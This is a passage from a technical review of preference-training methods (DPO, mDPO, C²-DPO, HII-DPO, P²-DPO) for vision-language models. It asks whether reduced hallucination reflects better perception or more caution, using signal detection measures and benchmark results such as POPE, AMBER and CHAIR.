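This is about 51% for $p = 0.134$, Qwen2.5-VL's average probability of "Yes" on the nodule images, and 5% for $p = 0.01$. If the model cannot detect the nodule at all, the occasional "Yes" is a lucky guess, so a pair that rewards it teaches the model to guess "Yes" more often.

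A model's own correct answers cover only the questions it sometimes gets right. Correct answers from other sources could cover the rest, but training on them seems to work less well. Yu and colleagues kept the questions and rejected answers the same and replaced the model's own correct answers with reference answers from the data sets. On Object HalBench, where models describe 300 images, 24.3% of descriptions mentioned an absent object after this training, compared with 13.7% after training with the model's own correct answers. The reference answers probably also differ from the model's in style, which would let the model learn to tell preferred from rejected answers by their style instead of by the image.

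### Preference training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested whether DPO needs the images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, then repeated the training with every image removed. Both models were given images when tested on MMHal-Bench, and the one trained without images scored about the same or slightly better.

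This shows that the improvement did not need the training images, but DPO with images may still have taught the model something visual. It raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six on a benchmark of 96 questions, so any visual learning could easily have been too small to measure. The result also comes from one small model from 2024, trained on preference pairs that another model had labelled.

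A second result from the same study supports the same conclusion. Giving DPO more pairs did not steadily improve Bunny's score, although one would expect steady improvement if the model were learning to read images from them.

### Removing a caption instead of the image

Ko and colleagues ran a similar test, but they removed a caption. Each of their training examples has an image, a question, an accurate description of part of the image, and a pair of answers. They measure how much the margin shrinks without the description, a quantity they call contextual preference gain:

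$$\text{CPG} = m(\text{image, question, caption}) - m(\text{image, question})$$

They trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants and computed this gain on 2,000 of the training examples. The gains clustered around zero for all three methods. Models with a higher gain also hallucinated less.

Ko and colleagues call this context blindness, but the result is little evidence of whether the model ignores the image, which was present in both conditions. A model that read the image perfectly would not need the caption, so its gain from the caption could also be near zero.

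The margin compares the trained model with the reference model, so the gain measures how much training changed the caption's influence. If the reference model already used captions well, the trained model could use them equally well and still have a gain of zero. The finding therefore supports only the narrower claim that standard preference training does not teach a model to rely more on the extra information it gets. Computing the same difference with and without the image would test image use directly.

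### Contrasting two images: mDPO

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One keeps the question and the better answer fixed and changes the image. The preferred image is the original $v$, and the rejected image $v'$ is a random crop of it:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w; v) - s(y_w; v')\,]\big)$$

Here $s(y_w; v)$ is the shift of the better answer when the model is given image $v$. A shift that doesn't depend on the image is the same for both images, so the difference is zero and the term stays at $\log 2$, which means the model can lower the term only by responding to the image.

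The other term is an anchor:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w; v) - \delta\big)$$

By default $\delta$ is zero. The anchor is included because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. With long answers, the loss can therefore decrease while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The team observed that preferred answers often lost probability.

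| Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.11 |
| Plain DPO | 2.28 |
| DPO with anchor | 2.36 |
| DPO with image term | 2.50 |
| mDPO (both terms) | 2.96 |

The image term contributes more than the anchor, and together they add far more than the sum of their separate gains. Perhaps the anchor stops the model from lowering the image term just by making the answer improbable given the cropped image. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO had a smaller advantage, scoring 2.39 against 2.14 for plain DPO. mDPO also reduced hallucination in descriptions, though Bunny then mentioned fewer of the objects present.

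About half of Bunny's gain over plain DPO comes from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image, where its score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. A model has to check the image to reject a false premise properly, but contradicting users more often in general would also raise this score. Bunny's counting score rose too, from 2.50 to 3.50, which is harder to explain by a tendency to contradict users.

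The image term also has a shortcut. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) points out that a cropped or noisy image looks unnatural, so the model can learn to reject such images without checking the details that the answer mentions. When Wang and colleagues used unrelated images instead of crops as the rejected images, Bunny's score fell from 2.96 to 2.81, presumably because the model could distinguish them from the originals too easily.

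There is also a mathematical objection. The expensive term $Z$ drops out of the DPO loss because both answers belong to the same input. With two images it does not, as *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) shows. The correct difference in reward is

$$\beta\,[\,s(y_w; v) - s(y_w; v')\,] + \beta\,[\log Z(x, v) - \log Z(x, v')]$$

and mDPO leaves out the second bracket. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes the missing part as an uncontrolled offset that differs from one training example to the next. This undermines the derivation of the image term more than its usefulness, since the term still penalizes an answer that is equally probable with either image.

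Swapping the preference labels between two images avoids both the objection and the image-blind shortcut. If $y$ is the better answer for one image and $y'$ for the other, developers can compare the two answers within each image. $Z$ then cancels in both comparisons, and an image-blind shift cannot get the average loss below $\log 2$. However, it is hard to find two natural-looking images that differ in just the right detail.

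### Rewarding the use of a caption: C²-DPO

C²-DPO, Ko and colleagues' own method, combines three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{with caption}) - \lambda_c \log\sigma(\text{CPG}) + \lambda_u L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{without caption})$$

The middle term rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The model could satisfy this term just by getting worse without the caption, so the last term keeps the better answer ahead even when the caption is absent. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are 0.3 or 0.5.

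The table gives the percentage of descriptions on Object HalBench that mention an absent object.

| Training | Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 52.7 |
| Plain DPO, no captions | 6.0 | 27.4 |
| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| C²-DPO | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Putting captions in the training input accounts for most of the improvement over plain DPO, about 80% for Qwen and 95% for LLaVA. The new terms add around one percentage point, or three descriptions in 300.

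An additional experiment comes closer to testing image use. Ko and colleagues created the weaker input by removing the image instead of the caption. Qwen's result on Object HalBench was again 1.6%. On AMBER, a benchmark with about a thousand images, 18.2% of its descriptions contained a hallucination, slightly more than the 17.5% after DPO with captions alone. Ko and colleagues suggest that removing the image takes away the evidence the answer should rest on. Another possible cause is the last term of the loss, which in this version trains the model to prefer the better answer without any image, the shortcut that such methods should prevent.

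### Removing an object from the scene: HII-DPO

Models often mention objects that are typical of a scene but missing from the image, such as a sink in a bathroom. Yang and colleagues base their training pairs on this tendency.

1. A detector finds an object in a photograph, and the software masks it repeatedly until the detector no longer finds it.
2. The model describes the masked photograph ten times. The team keeps the photograph if at least five descriptions still mention the missing object.
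3. The model writes further descriptions of the photographs that remain. From these, the team picks two that begin identically and then diverge, one with an accurate sentence and the other with a sentence that mentions an absent object.
4. Ordinary DPO trains the model to prefer the accurate sentence.

When an object is masked, the rest of the scene still suggests it, so the model's usual guess is wrong. If the sink in a bathroom image is masked, for example, the training pair penalizes mentioning a sink. Other pairs may reward mentioning a visible sink, but nothing ensures that they are equally common. The model can therefore lower the loss by becoming less likely to mention sinks in bathrooms, without getting better at seeing whether one is there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can be lowered through either change and regard both as useful.

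They tested the result on about 800 other photographs with a masked object. The table shows how often, in per cent, a model answered yes when asked whether the masked object was visible, and how often it mentioned the object in a free description.

| Model | Direct question, before | Direct question, after | Description, before | Description, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2 | 28.1 | 68.6 | 18.8 |
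| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 4.1 | 4.7 | 59.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.6 | 2.2 | 47.0 | 17.4 |

When asked directly whether a missing object was in the image, the two Qwen models rarely answered yes, yet they mentioned it in about half of their descriptions. Training cut the mentions by well over half and left the direct answers nearly unchanged. This is consistent with training changing which answers a model selects, so that a model that can already detect that the object is missing stops naming it out of habit. But because the object is missing from every test image, a model that tends to answer no would also do well on the direct question.

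HII-DPO was compared with plain DPO only on the 13B model. After plain DPO, the model mentioned the missing object in 35.0% of descriptions, twice the rate after HII-DPO. On the direct question, the rates were close, at 46.2% after plain DPO and 43.8% after HII-DPO. Plain DPO used different training pairs, so the gap in descriptions cannot be attributed to the masked photographs alone. A better control is LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on photographs with randomly chosen objects masked. It mentioned the missing object in 37.2% of descriptions, compared with 18.8% when it was trained on masked photographs that had misled the model.

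Yang and colleagues also tried a loss like mDPO's, with masked photographs as the rejected images. Hallucination fell even further, but scores on general questions dropped slightly. Most of an accurate description remains true when one object is masked, so this loss also penalizes true statements. They warn that it makes models less likely to give detail.

### Pairs from clearer and poorer images: P²-DPO

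Zhang, Li and colleagues start from cases where a model attends to the right region but still answers wrongly. Their method, P²-DPO, creates preference pairs by changing the model's visual input.

One method builds two kinds of preference pairs without human labels. For the first kind, it uses the model's attention to find the important region of the image and crops it. The model answers once with the original image plus the crop and once with that region partly erased, and the answer from the clearer view is treated as the better one. For the second kind, the better answer comes from the clean image and the worse one from a noisy copy, and the model then trains on the noisy copy.

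The answers within a pair may still differ in style, because the clearer view comes with a specially written prompt. A further term, the calibration loss, deals with this by comparing the same answer under two views. It rewards a high value of

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, \text{image and crop})}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, \text{erased image})}$$

If the model ignores the image, this value is zero for any answer, and making the answer more probable in general does not change it.

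LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.43 on MMHal-Bench when trained with P²-DPO, compared with 2.08 when trained with plain DPO on human-corrected answers. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, P²-DPO raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) from plain DPO's 86.4 to 87.4. Without the calibration loss, P²-DPO scored 86.2, so on this test the new pairs alone did no better than the human-corrected ones. P²-DPO also beat plain DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but on the 3B version its overall accuracy was slightly lower on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions.

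When its attention was strongly concentrated on the correct area of a photograph, LLaVA correctly answered 66.3% of questions about text in the photograph before training, 65.7% after plain DPO and 70.1% after P²-DPO. Plain DPO thus did not help the model use what it was attending to, and P²-DPO helped a little. Training also changes attention, so the three models may not have answered exactly the same questions.

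Even when a model attends to a word in the image, the image tokens may not contain enough detail to read it. The better answer in a P²-DPO pair may come from text that was legible only in the crop, but the main DPO term trains the model to give that answer from the original image. If resizing has blurred the letters beyond recovery, the model can lower the loss on that pair only by guessing the word.

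## Whether fewer hallucinations mean better perception or more caution

Researchers mostly measure the success of preference training by how much less a model hallucinates afterwards. A model can name fewer absent objects because it has become better at recognizing what an image contains, or because it now needs more evidence before it names anything. In the second case, it will also leave out more objects that are present. A hallucination rate counts only the absent objects a model names, so researchers also have to count the present objects it leaves out to distinguish the two explanations.

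### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology since the 1960s, provides a separate measure for each explanation. Suppose a test asks a model many times whether some object is in a picture. The hit rate $H$ is the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of "yes" answers when it is not. Neither rate is enough alone because, as *GeoContext* (2026) points out, a model that always answers "no" is right whenever the correct answer is no, yet it cannot tell the two cases apart.

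The theory assumes that every picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for the object. For pictures without the object, the amounts follow a bell curve, and for pictures with it they follow a second curve further to the right. The observer answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the two curves have the same spread, two formulas recover the distance between them and the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives them as

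$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ again converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the curves in units of their spread. According to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a $d'$ of 0 corresponds to guessing, 1 to 69% correct and 2 to 84% correct on a balanced test. These percentages hold for a threshold halfway between the curves. The criterion, $c$, is the distance from that halfway point to the actual threshold. It is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one who says yes readily.

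In the following invented case, training changes a model's answers from the first column to the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate $H$ | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False alarm rate $F$ | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| $z(H)$ | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| $z(F)$ | −0.52 | −0.99 |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Criterion $c$ | −0.16 | +0.30 |
| Accuracy if half the pictures contain the object | 75.0% | 74.5% |

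False alarms fall by almost half, but $d'$ does not change. The model has become more cautious, and as a result it misses more objects.

Plotting $H$ against $F$ for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A model that only becomes more cautious moves down the same curve, while a model with a higher $d'$ has a higher curve. Radiologists have compared their performance this way almost exclusively since Lee Lusted introduced the method to their field in 1971, according to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists’ performance by visual search task*. The radiologists rate their confidence instead of answering yes or no, so one session gives several points on the curve. The area under the curve summarizes discrimination but not caution, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that two models with the same area can have very different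 criteria.

Sensitivity ($d'$) is measured from a model's answers, so it depends on every step from image to reply. It can rise because the model perceives more, makes better use of what it already perceived, or loses a habit of answering by type of scene. Suppose half the pictures of bathrooms and half the pictures of garages contain a sink, but the model tends to say yes to a sink in any bathroom and no to a sink in any garage. The model then has a different threshold for saying yes in each kind of scene, and pooling the answers lowers $d'$, as random noise would. Training that removes the habit would raise $d'$ without any change in perception. A higher $d'$ therefore rules out caution as the only explanation, but does not show that perception improved.

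### Reluctance in human readers

Berbaum's group has observed two versions of satisfaction of search, the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. Radiologists miss more abnormalities in both, so the misses alone don't show which version occurred. In the group's early studies with chest films, adding a nodule lowered the ROC curve for the other abnormalities, which means readers had become worse at telling them from normal anatomy. When the group repeated the experiment with digital X-rays in 2015, the extra nodule left accuracy unchanged but made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. They moved along the same ROC curve, missing more real abnormalities and raising fewer false alarms.

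Rare targets have a similar effect. Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered displays for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. In a breast screening service, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had added to the normal workload, but 12% of the same cancers in a test set where half the cases were positive. False alarms were also less common when targets were rare, and researchers attributed most of the effect to the criterion in later experiments.

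The shift is reasonable if the aim is to be right as often as possible. For an observer who encounters the object in a fraction $p$ of cases, the best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This criterion is zero when $p$ is one half and grows as the object becomes rarer. With a $d'$ of 1.37 and the object present in 20% of cases, the criterion is about 1.0. The observer then reports only 37% of the objects present, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. It gets 84% of answers right, compared with 75% at a neutral criterion.

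A preference data set in which "No" is usually the preferred answer can put a model in the same position. The model raises its criterion for answering "Yes" and so misses more objects in a test where half the answers should be yes. Pairs of long descriptions may have a similar effect if most rejected descriptions contain something invented and few are rejected for leaving something out.

### What the benchmarks count

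CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the most common measure of hallucination in image descriptions. A model describes photographs, and software compares the objects named in each description with the photograph's labels. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong, and CHAIRs is the share of descriptions with at least one wrong object. AMBER uses a variant of CHAIRi and adds coverage, the share of labelled objects that the description mentions.

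POPE has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and the object is present in half of them. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in photographs generally, or because they often appear alongside objects that are in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest. On MMHal-Bench, a language model compares each answer with a reference, scores it and marks whether it contains a hallucination.

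The table shows what happens to each measure if a model becomes more cautious and nothing else changes.

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of more caution |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIRi, CHAIRs | Wrong objects in descriptions | Improves |
| AMBER coverage | Labelled objects that the description mentions | Gets worse |
| POPE accuracy | Correct yes-or-no answers | Improves if the model said yes too readily, otherwise gets worse |
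| MMHal-Bench score | Quality as judged by a language model | Depends on the question and the judge |

CHAIRi improves because of the shape of the ROC curve. If an image contains $N_p$ objects and there are $N_a$ absent ones that the model might plausibly mention, the share of wrong mentions is

$$\frac{N_a F}{N_p H + N_a F}$$

With ten present and ten absent objects, the rates in the invented case give 3 wrong mentions out of 11 before training and 1.6 out of 8.1 after. The hallucination rate falls from 27% to 20%, although the model discriminates no better than before. Coverage falls from 80% to 65%, which shows that the model also mentions fewer of the objects that are present. The two figures together are not enough to calculate $d'$, because a description has no fixed list of absent objects that the model could have named but did not.

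Deleting one sentence from a model's descriptions can improve CHAIR about as much as training. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer its own descriptions over copies with invented sentences added. The share of descriptions with a wrong object fell from 51.0% to 38.1%. In a separate analysis, the team deleted the fifth sentence from the original model's descriptions, and the share fell to 37.0%. Models tend to name the obvious objects first and guess towards the end, so cutting later sentences removes many errors.

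### Coverage in the mDPO results

Wang and colleagues developed mDPO to make preference training depend on the image, and they report both coverage and hallucination. The table gives their AMBER results in per cent.

| Model | Training | Wrong mentions (CHAIR) | Coverage | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | None | 9.8 | 75.6 | 64.9 |
| | Plain DPO | 7.9 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
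| | mDPO | 4.9 | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.4 | 51.8 | 34.7 |
| | Plain DPO | 6.5 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| | mDPO | 4.4 | 52.4 | 24.5 |

On Bunny, mDPO halved the share of wrong mentions to 4.9%, and coverage fell by 8.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues call the loss minor compared with the gain. They may be right, but greater caution would produce the same pattern, and the table does not show how much coverage Bunny would have lost if it had reached 4.9% without mDPO, only by being more cautious.

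Plain DPO on LLaVA raised coverage and lowered the share of mentions that were wrong. Caution lowers coverage, so it cannot be the whole explanation. But about as many descriptions contained a hallucination as before, and if correct mentions grew in proportion to coverage, the number of wrong mentions fell by only about 7%. The share fell mainly because the model named more of what was there. On MMHal-Bench, the same training raised the share of hallucinated answers from 57% to 65%.

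The mDPO result on LLaVA is better evidence of improved perception. By the same rough estimate, wrong mentions fell by about 40% with no loss of coverage. mDPO therefore seems to have made LLaVA's descriptions more accurate but reduced how much the other model described, although each result comes from a single training run.

### Stopping the untrained model early

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measured how much of the gain from preference training a model without that training can reproduce by saying less. The study covers four public models that other teams had trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLAIF-V learned from feedback from open models, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, CSR from scores it partly gave itself, and HA-DPO from pairs with inserted hallucinations.

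A language model ends its answer by generating a special end marker. Lee added a constant to the marker's score at every step so that the untrained model stopped sooner. For each trained model, Lee picked the constant that gave the untrained model the same recall, which is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention. Any remaining difference in hallucination could not be due to a difference in recall. The table gives the results on 500 photographs.

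| Model | Recall (%) | Wrong mentions (%) | Wrong mentions, untrained model stopped at the same recall (%) | Share of the gain that stopping reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.5 | 14.4 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 77% |
| CSR | 66.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2 | 12.1 | 10.6 | Gain too small to say |

On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares for the first three models were 58%, 61% and 74%, and the remaining gain was statistically significant for all three. On AMBER the shares varied more, at 20%, 64% and 103%. RLAIF-V's share was only 20% because it lost almost no coverage on that benchmark.

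These shares do not mean that the trained models simply stop early. RLAIF-V writes slightly longer descriptions than the untrained model (93 words against 90) but names 2.2 kinds of object per description instead of 3.2, so matching the two by length would have hidden the effect. In Lee's test, stopping early reproduced at most 22% of the gain for the first three models. The trained models keep most of the objects that the untrained model names first and drop many of those it names late. Of the objects the untrained model named correctly, the first three models left out 3% to 7% of those in the first third of its list and 36% to 51% of those in the last third.

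The remaining gain is also not a clean measure of better discrimination, because a better form of caution than stopping early might reproduce more of it. When Lee asked the untrained model to describe the images briefly, it hallucinated somewhat less than the early-stopping version did at the same recall, though the difference was statistically clear only on AMBER.

Lee also tried the reverse, lowering the end marker's score so that the trained models wrote more. If the models had only been stopping too soon, the longer descriptions should have included the missing objects. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall, and at least 94% of the object mentions they added repeated something already in the description. The untrained model's description of the same photograph named about half of the objects the trained models had missed. Asking the trained models directly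 about each missing object, or using a probe, would show whether they still detect it but leave it out.

Another test separates RLAIF-V from the others. Lee took the untrained model's descriptions and measured how much training had changed the log-probability of each object word in them. In RLAIF-V, the log-probability fell by an average of 2.7 for objects in the photograph and 6.9 for absent objects. The general drop shows more caution, but the model had become especially unlikely to name absent objects. Most of the gap disappeared when the prompt contained a different photograph, so the image affected which words RLAIF-V suppressed. In CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO, the gap was small and no larger with the right photograph than with the wrong one.

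*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that change how a model writes its answers without retraining it, on three models. Here too, fewer hallucinations often came with lower recall, lower coverage or less detail.

### Yes-or-no answers before and after training

No published study of preference training appears to report $d'$ and $c$ before and after, but two from November 2026 give enough figures to calculate them. Lee lists each model's POPE accuracy $A$ and its share of "yes" answers $Y$. Half of the correct answers are yes, so

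$$H = A + Y - \tfrac12, \qquad F = Y - A + \tfrac12$$

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on about 8,400 pairs. They report accuracy, recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), from which the same quantities can be calculated. The table shows the results on the adversarial questions. The two studies' figures for the untrained model are almost identical.

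| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| RLAIF-V | 0.66 | 0.03 | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.77 | 0.08 | 2.18 | 0.35 |
| CSR | 0.79 | 0.09 | 2.17 | 0.28 |
| HA-DPO | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2.11 | 0.38 |
| Plain DPO (Alqahtani and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.18 | 0.31 |

The criterion rose in every case and sensitivity barely changed. RLAIF-V resembles the invented case at the start of this section. Its false alarms fell by two thirds, but it missed a third of the objects instead of a fifth. Its accuracy dropped from 85.1% to 81.7% because the model was already cautious on these questions before preference optimization.

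RLAIF-V's $d'$ rose by 0.16, but a more direct test suggests that this rise comes from the formula's assumption of equal spread. Lee added a constant to the untrained model's preference for "yes" over "no" so that it answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V. Its accuracy was then within 0.2 percentage points of RLAIF-V's on all three versions of POPE. On a balanced test, two models with the same accuracy and the same share of "yes" answers have the same hit rate and false alarm rate, so RLAIF-V lies on the untrained model's ROC curve for these questions. Adding a constant reaches the same point without further training. The other three models' accuracy was also within 0.8 points of that of a shifted untrained model.

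CSR's recall in descriptions fell by 14.5 points, but its answers to direct questions hardly changed. Similarly, the model that Alqahtani and colleagues trained named a wrong object in 37.7% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, down from 53.0%, while its false alarms on POPE fell by less than one point. A model evidently has one threshold for mentioning an object unprompted and another for confirming it when asked, and preference training on descriptions mostly changes the first. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen models mention absent objects in descriptions but deny that those objects are present when asked directly.

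Training also does not always make models more cautious. A fifth model, POVID, answered "yes" to 48.3% of the adversarial questions, up from 43.9% before training, and was no more accurate than an untrained model adjusted to answer "yes" equally often. The training pairs may be one reason. *VaPR* (2025) found that the POVID model learned to rank its pairs almost perfectly very early in training, and suggests that it may have relied on differences in length and style.

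Accuracy alone can hide whether a model's perception has changed or only its tendency to give a particular answer. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with plain DPO. A score that combines accuracy and coverage in AMBER descriptions rose from 76.5 to 77.7, but accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions fell from 83.9% to 71.8%. The model may have become worse at telling the cases apart, or just much more likely to give one of the two answers. Accuracy can also rise without better perception. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of building damage, points out that if most buildings in a test are badly damaged, a model can score better just by calling more of them badly damaged.

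### Hedging

Models can also become more cautious in their wording. Liang and colleagues found in November 2026 that DPO on pairs labelled by a language model made LLaVA-1.5-7B hedge more. Phrases like "seems to be" became about four times as common. The share of responses with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% for AMBER descriptions and from 11% to 55% for the shorter MMHal-Bench answers. The labels favoured hedged answers even among pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 15%.

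CHAIR counts "there appears to be a bottle" the same as "there is a bottle", so hedging does not directly improve a model's CHAIR score. It can improve the MMHal-Bench score, because the judge models give hedged wording higher scores. Hedges would help users if the model attached them mainly to objects it was wrong about, since users could then treat those objects as doubtful. When almost every description contains a hedge, its presence gives users little information about which descriptions are wrong.

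The same training reduced wrong mentions on AMBER from 7.7% to 5.8% and raised coverage from 51.8% to 54.3%. The model sounded less certain but named more of the objects, so hedging is a poor indicator of whether a model is leaving objects out.

### Fewer errors at the same coverage

Some models hallucinate less without losing coverage, which is the clearest evidence that caution is not the full explanation. Liang and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to label pairs of answers by how well the image supported each one. When the answers came from twelve other models, the preferred one was shorter in 76% of pairs, and the typical gap in length was 52%. LLaVA-1.5-7B learned from these pairs to say less, and its coverage fell from 51.8% to 48.0%. When the pairs came from each model's own answers, the typical gap was only 14%, and coverage held up.

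| Model, trained on its own answers | Wrong mentions (%), before → after | Coverage (%), before → after | Descriptions with a hallucination (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7 → 5.1 | 51.8 → 51.0 | 35.6 → 23.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.6 → 4.5 | 51.8 → 52.4 | 30.8 → 20.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.5 → 5.9 | 71.2 → 71.1 | 62.4 → 45.4 |

A model that only raised its threshold would have lost more coverage than this. Much of the loss in other studies may therefore come from pairs in which the better answer is usually shorter. The choice of label also mattered. Liang and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, both trained on the other models' answers, on 442 images where the two named the same correct objects. Hallucinations appeared in 31.7% of descriptions from the version trained on the language model's labels and 15.8% from the version trained on the image-support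 labels.

Long and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with reinforcement learning. When they gave one reward to a whole description, a single wrong object could count against every correct one, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to describe less. Its combined score for accuracy and coverage fell from 76.5 to between 61.1 and 69.9, depending on the algorithm. They then scored each clause separately, rewarding correct objects that the description had not yet named and penalizing clauses that named no object. This required knowing which objects were absent as well as present, so they had a model label 5,000 photographs for 160 kinds of object and checked samples by hand. Coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the hallucination rate stayed just under 5%.

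Caution alone doesn't explain these models' results, because they also mention more objects. But they may have registered those objects before preference optimization and only learned to mention them. Liang and colleagues froze the encoder and projector in their experiments, so the gains came from how the language model used unchanged image tokens.

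## Whether preference training changes the vision encoder

Most preference-training experiments freeze at least the vision encoder, but a few train both the encoder and the projector. In some of these, researchers then tested the trained encoder without a language model, so that a change in how the full model generates answers could not affect the score.

### How a preference pair reaches the encoder

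Let $E$ stand for the image tokens and $\phi$ for the parameters of the encoder and projector that produce them. If $\phi$ is trainable, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, v)}{\partial E} - \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, v)}{\partial E}\right]$$

The bracket compares how the log-probabilities of the two answers change with a small change in the image tokens. If both answers begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms, so they cancel. Supervised fine-tuning has only the first term, so every word of the good answer affects the encoder.

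*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a window has curtains. Both answers say yes and use the same words until one calls the curtains floral and the other calls them white. Under DPO, only the words from that point on change the encoder. When the team mapped the gradients over the image, those from DPO were concentrated on the regions relevant to the question, while those from supervised fine-tuning were more scattered. For requests to describe a whole photograph, both kinds spread across the image. The maps cover only a handful of examples, and they show where the gradients are concentrated, not whether the encoder improves.

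### DPO and supervised fine-tuning on the same items

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO on models that combined Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with SigLIP2 vision encoders of 86 million to 1 billion. They first trained each model on 3.2 million examples. They then trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 preferred answers, and another with DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones. All parts of the model were trainable throughout.

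The team tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four categories. With the 3-billion-parameter language model and the encoder SigLIP2-L/16, DPO led by 4.2 points on reading text and charts and by 2.4 points on vision-centric questions, which test skills such as counting and judging depth. It led by only 0.3 points on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. This is the pattern one would expect if DPO had improved the model's vision.

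However, much of DPO's lead on text and charts has a simpler explanation. About 60% of that lead comes from ChartQA, one of the four tests in the category. Some of the preferred answers in the training data contain long written reasoning, and learning to reproduce them may worsen a model's short answers. The team repeated the comparison on data with shorter answers, using a slightly larger encoder. The table shows DPO's lead in percentage points.

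| Training answers | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| No marked reasoning, under 60 words | 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.6 |
| Under 30 words | 0.1 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

The lead on text and charts almost disappeared, while the lead on vision-centric tasks remained. With a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, both leads shrank, to 0.8 and 1.3 points in the last setting.

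Caution does not explain the difference between the methods either. The precision and recall that Song and colleagues report for POPE imply a sensitivity $d'$ of 2.51 after DPO and 2.16 after supervised fine-tuning for the smallest language model, and 2.52 and 2.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### The encoder tested alone

To test the visual parts separately, the team detached them from the language model and trained a linear probe on the vectors that the language model would have received. The probe classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories. Its accuracy was higher after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, by 1.8 points for one model and 2.0 points for another (50.5% against 48.5%). The size of the language model used in training had a larger effect. After DPO, an encoder trained with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points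 higher than one trained with the smallest.

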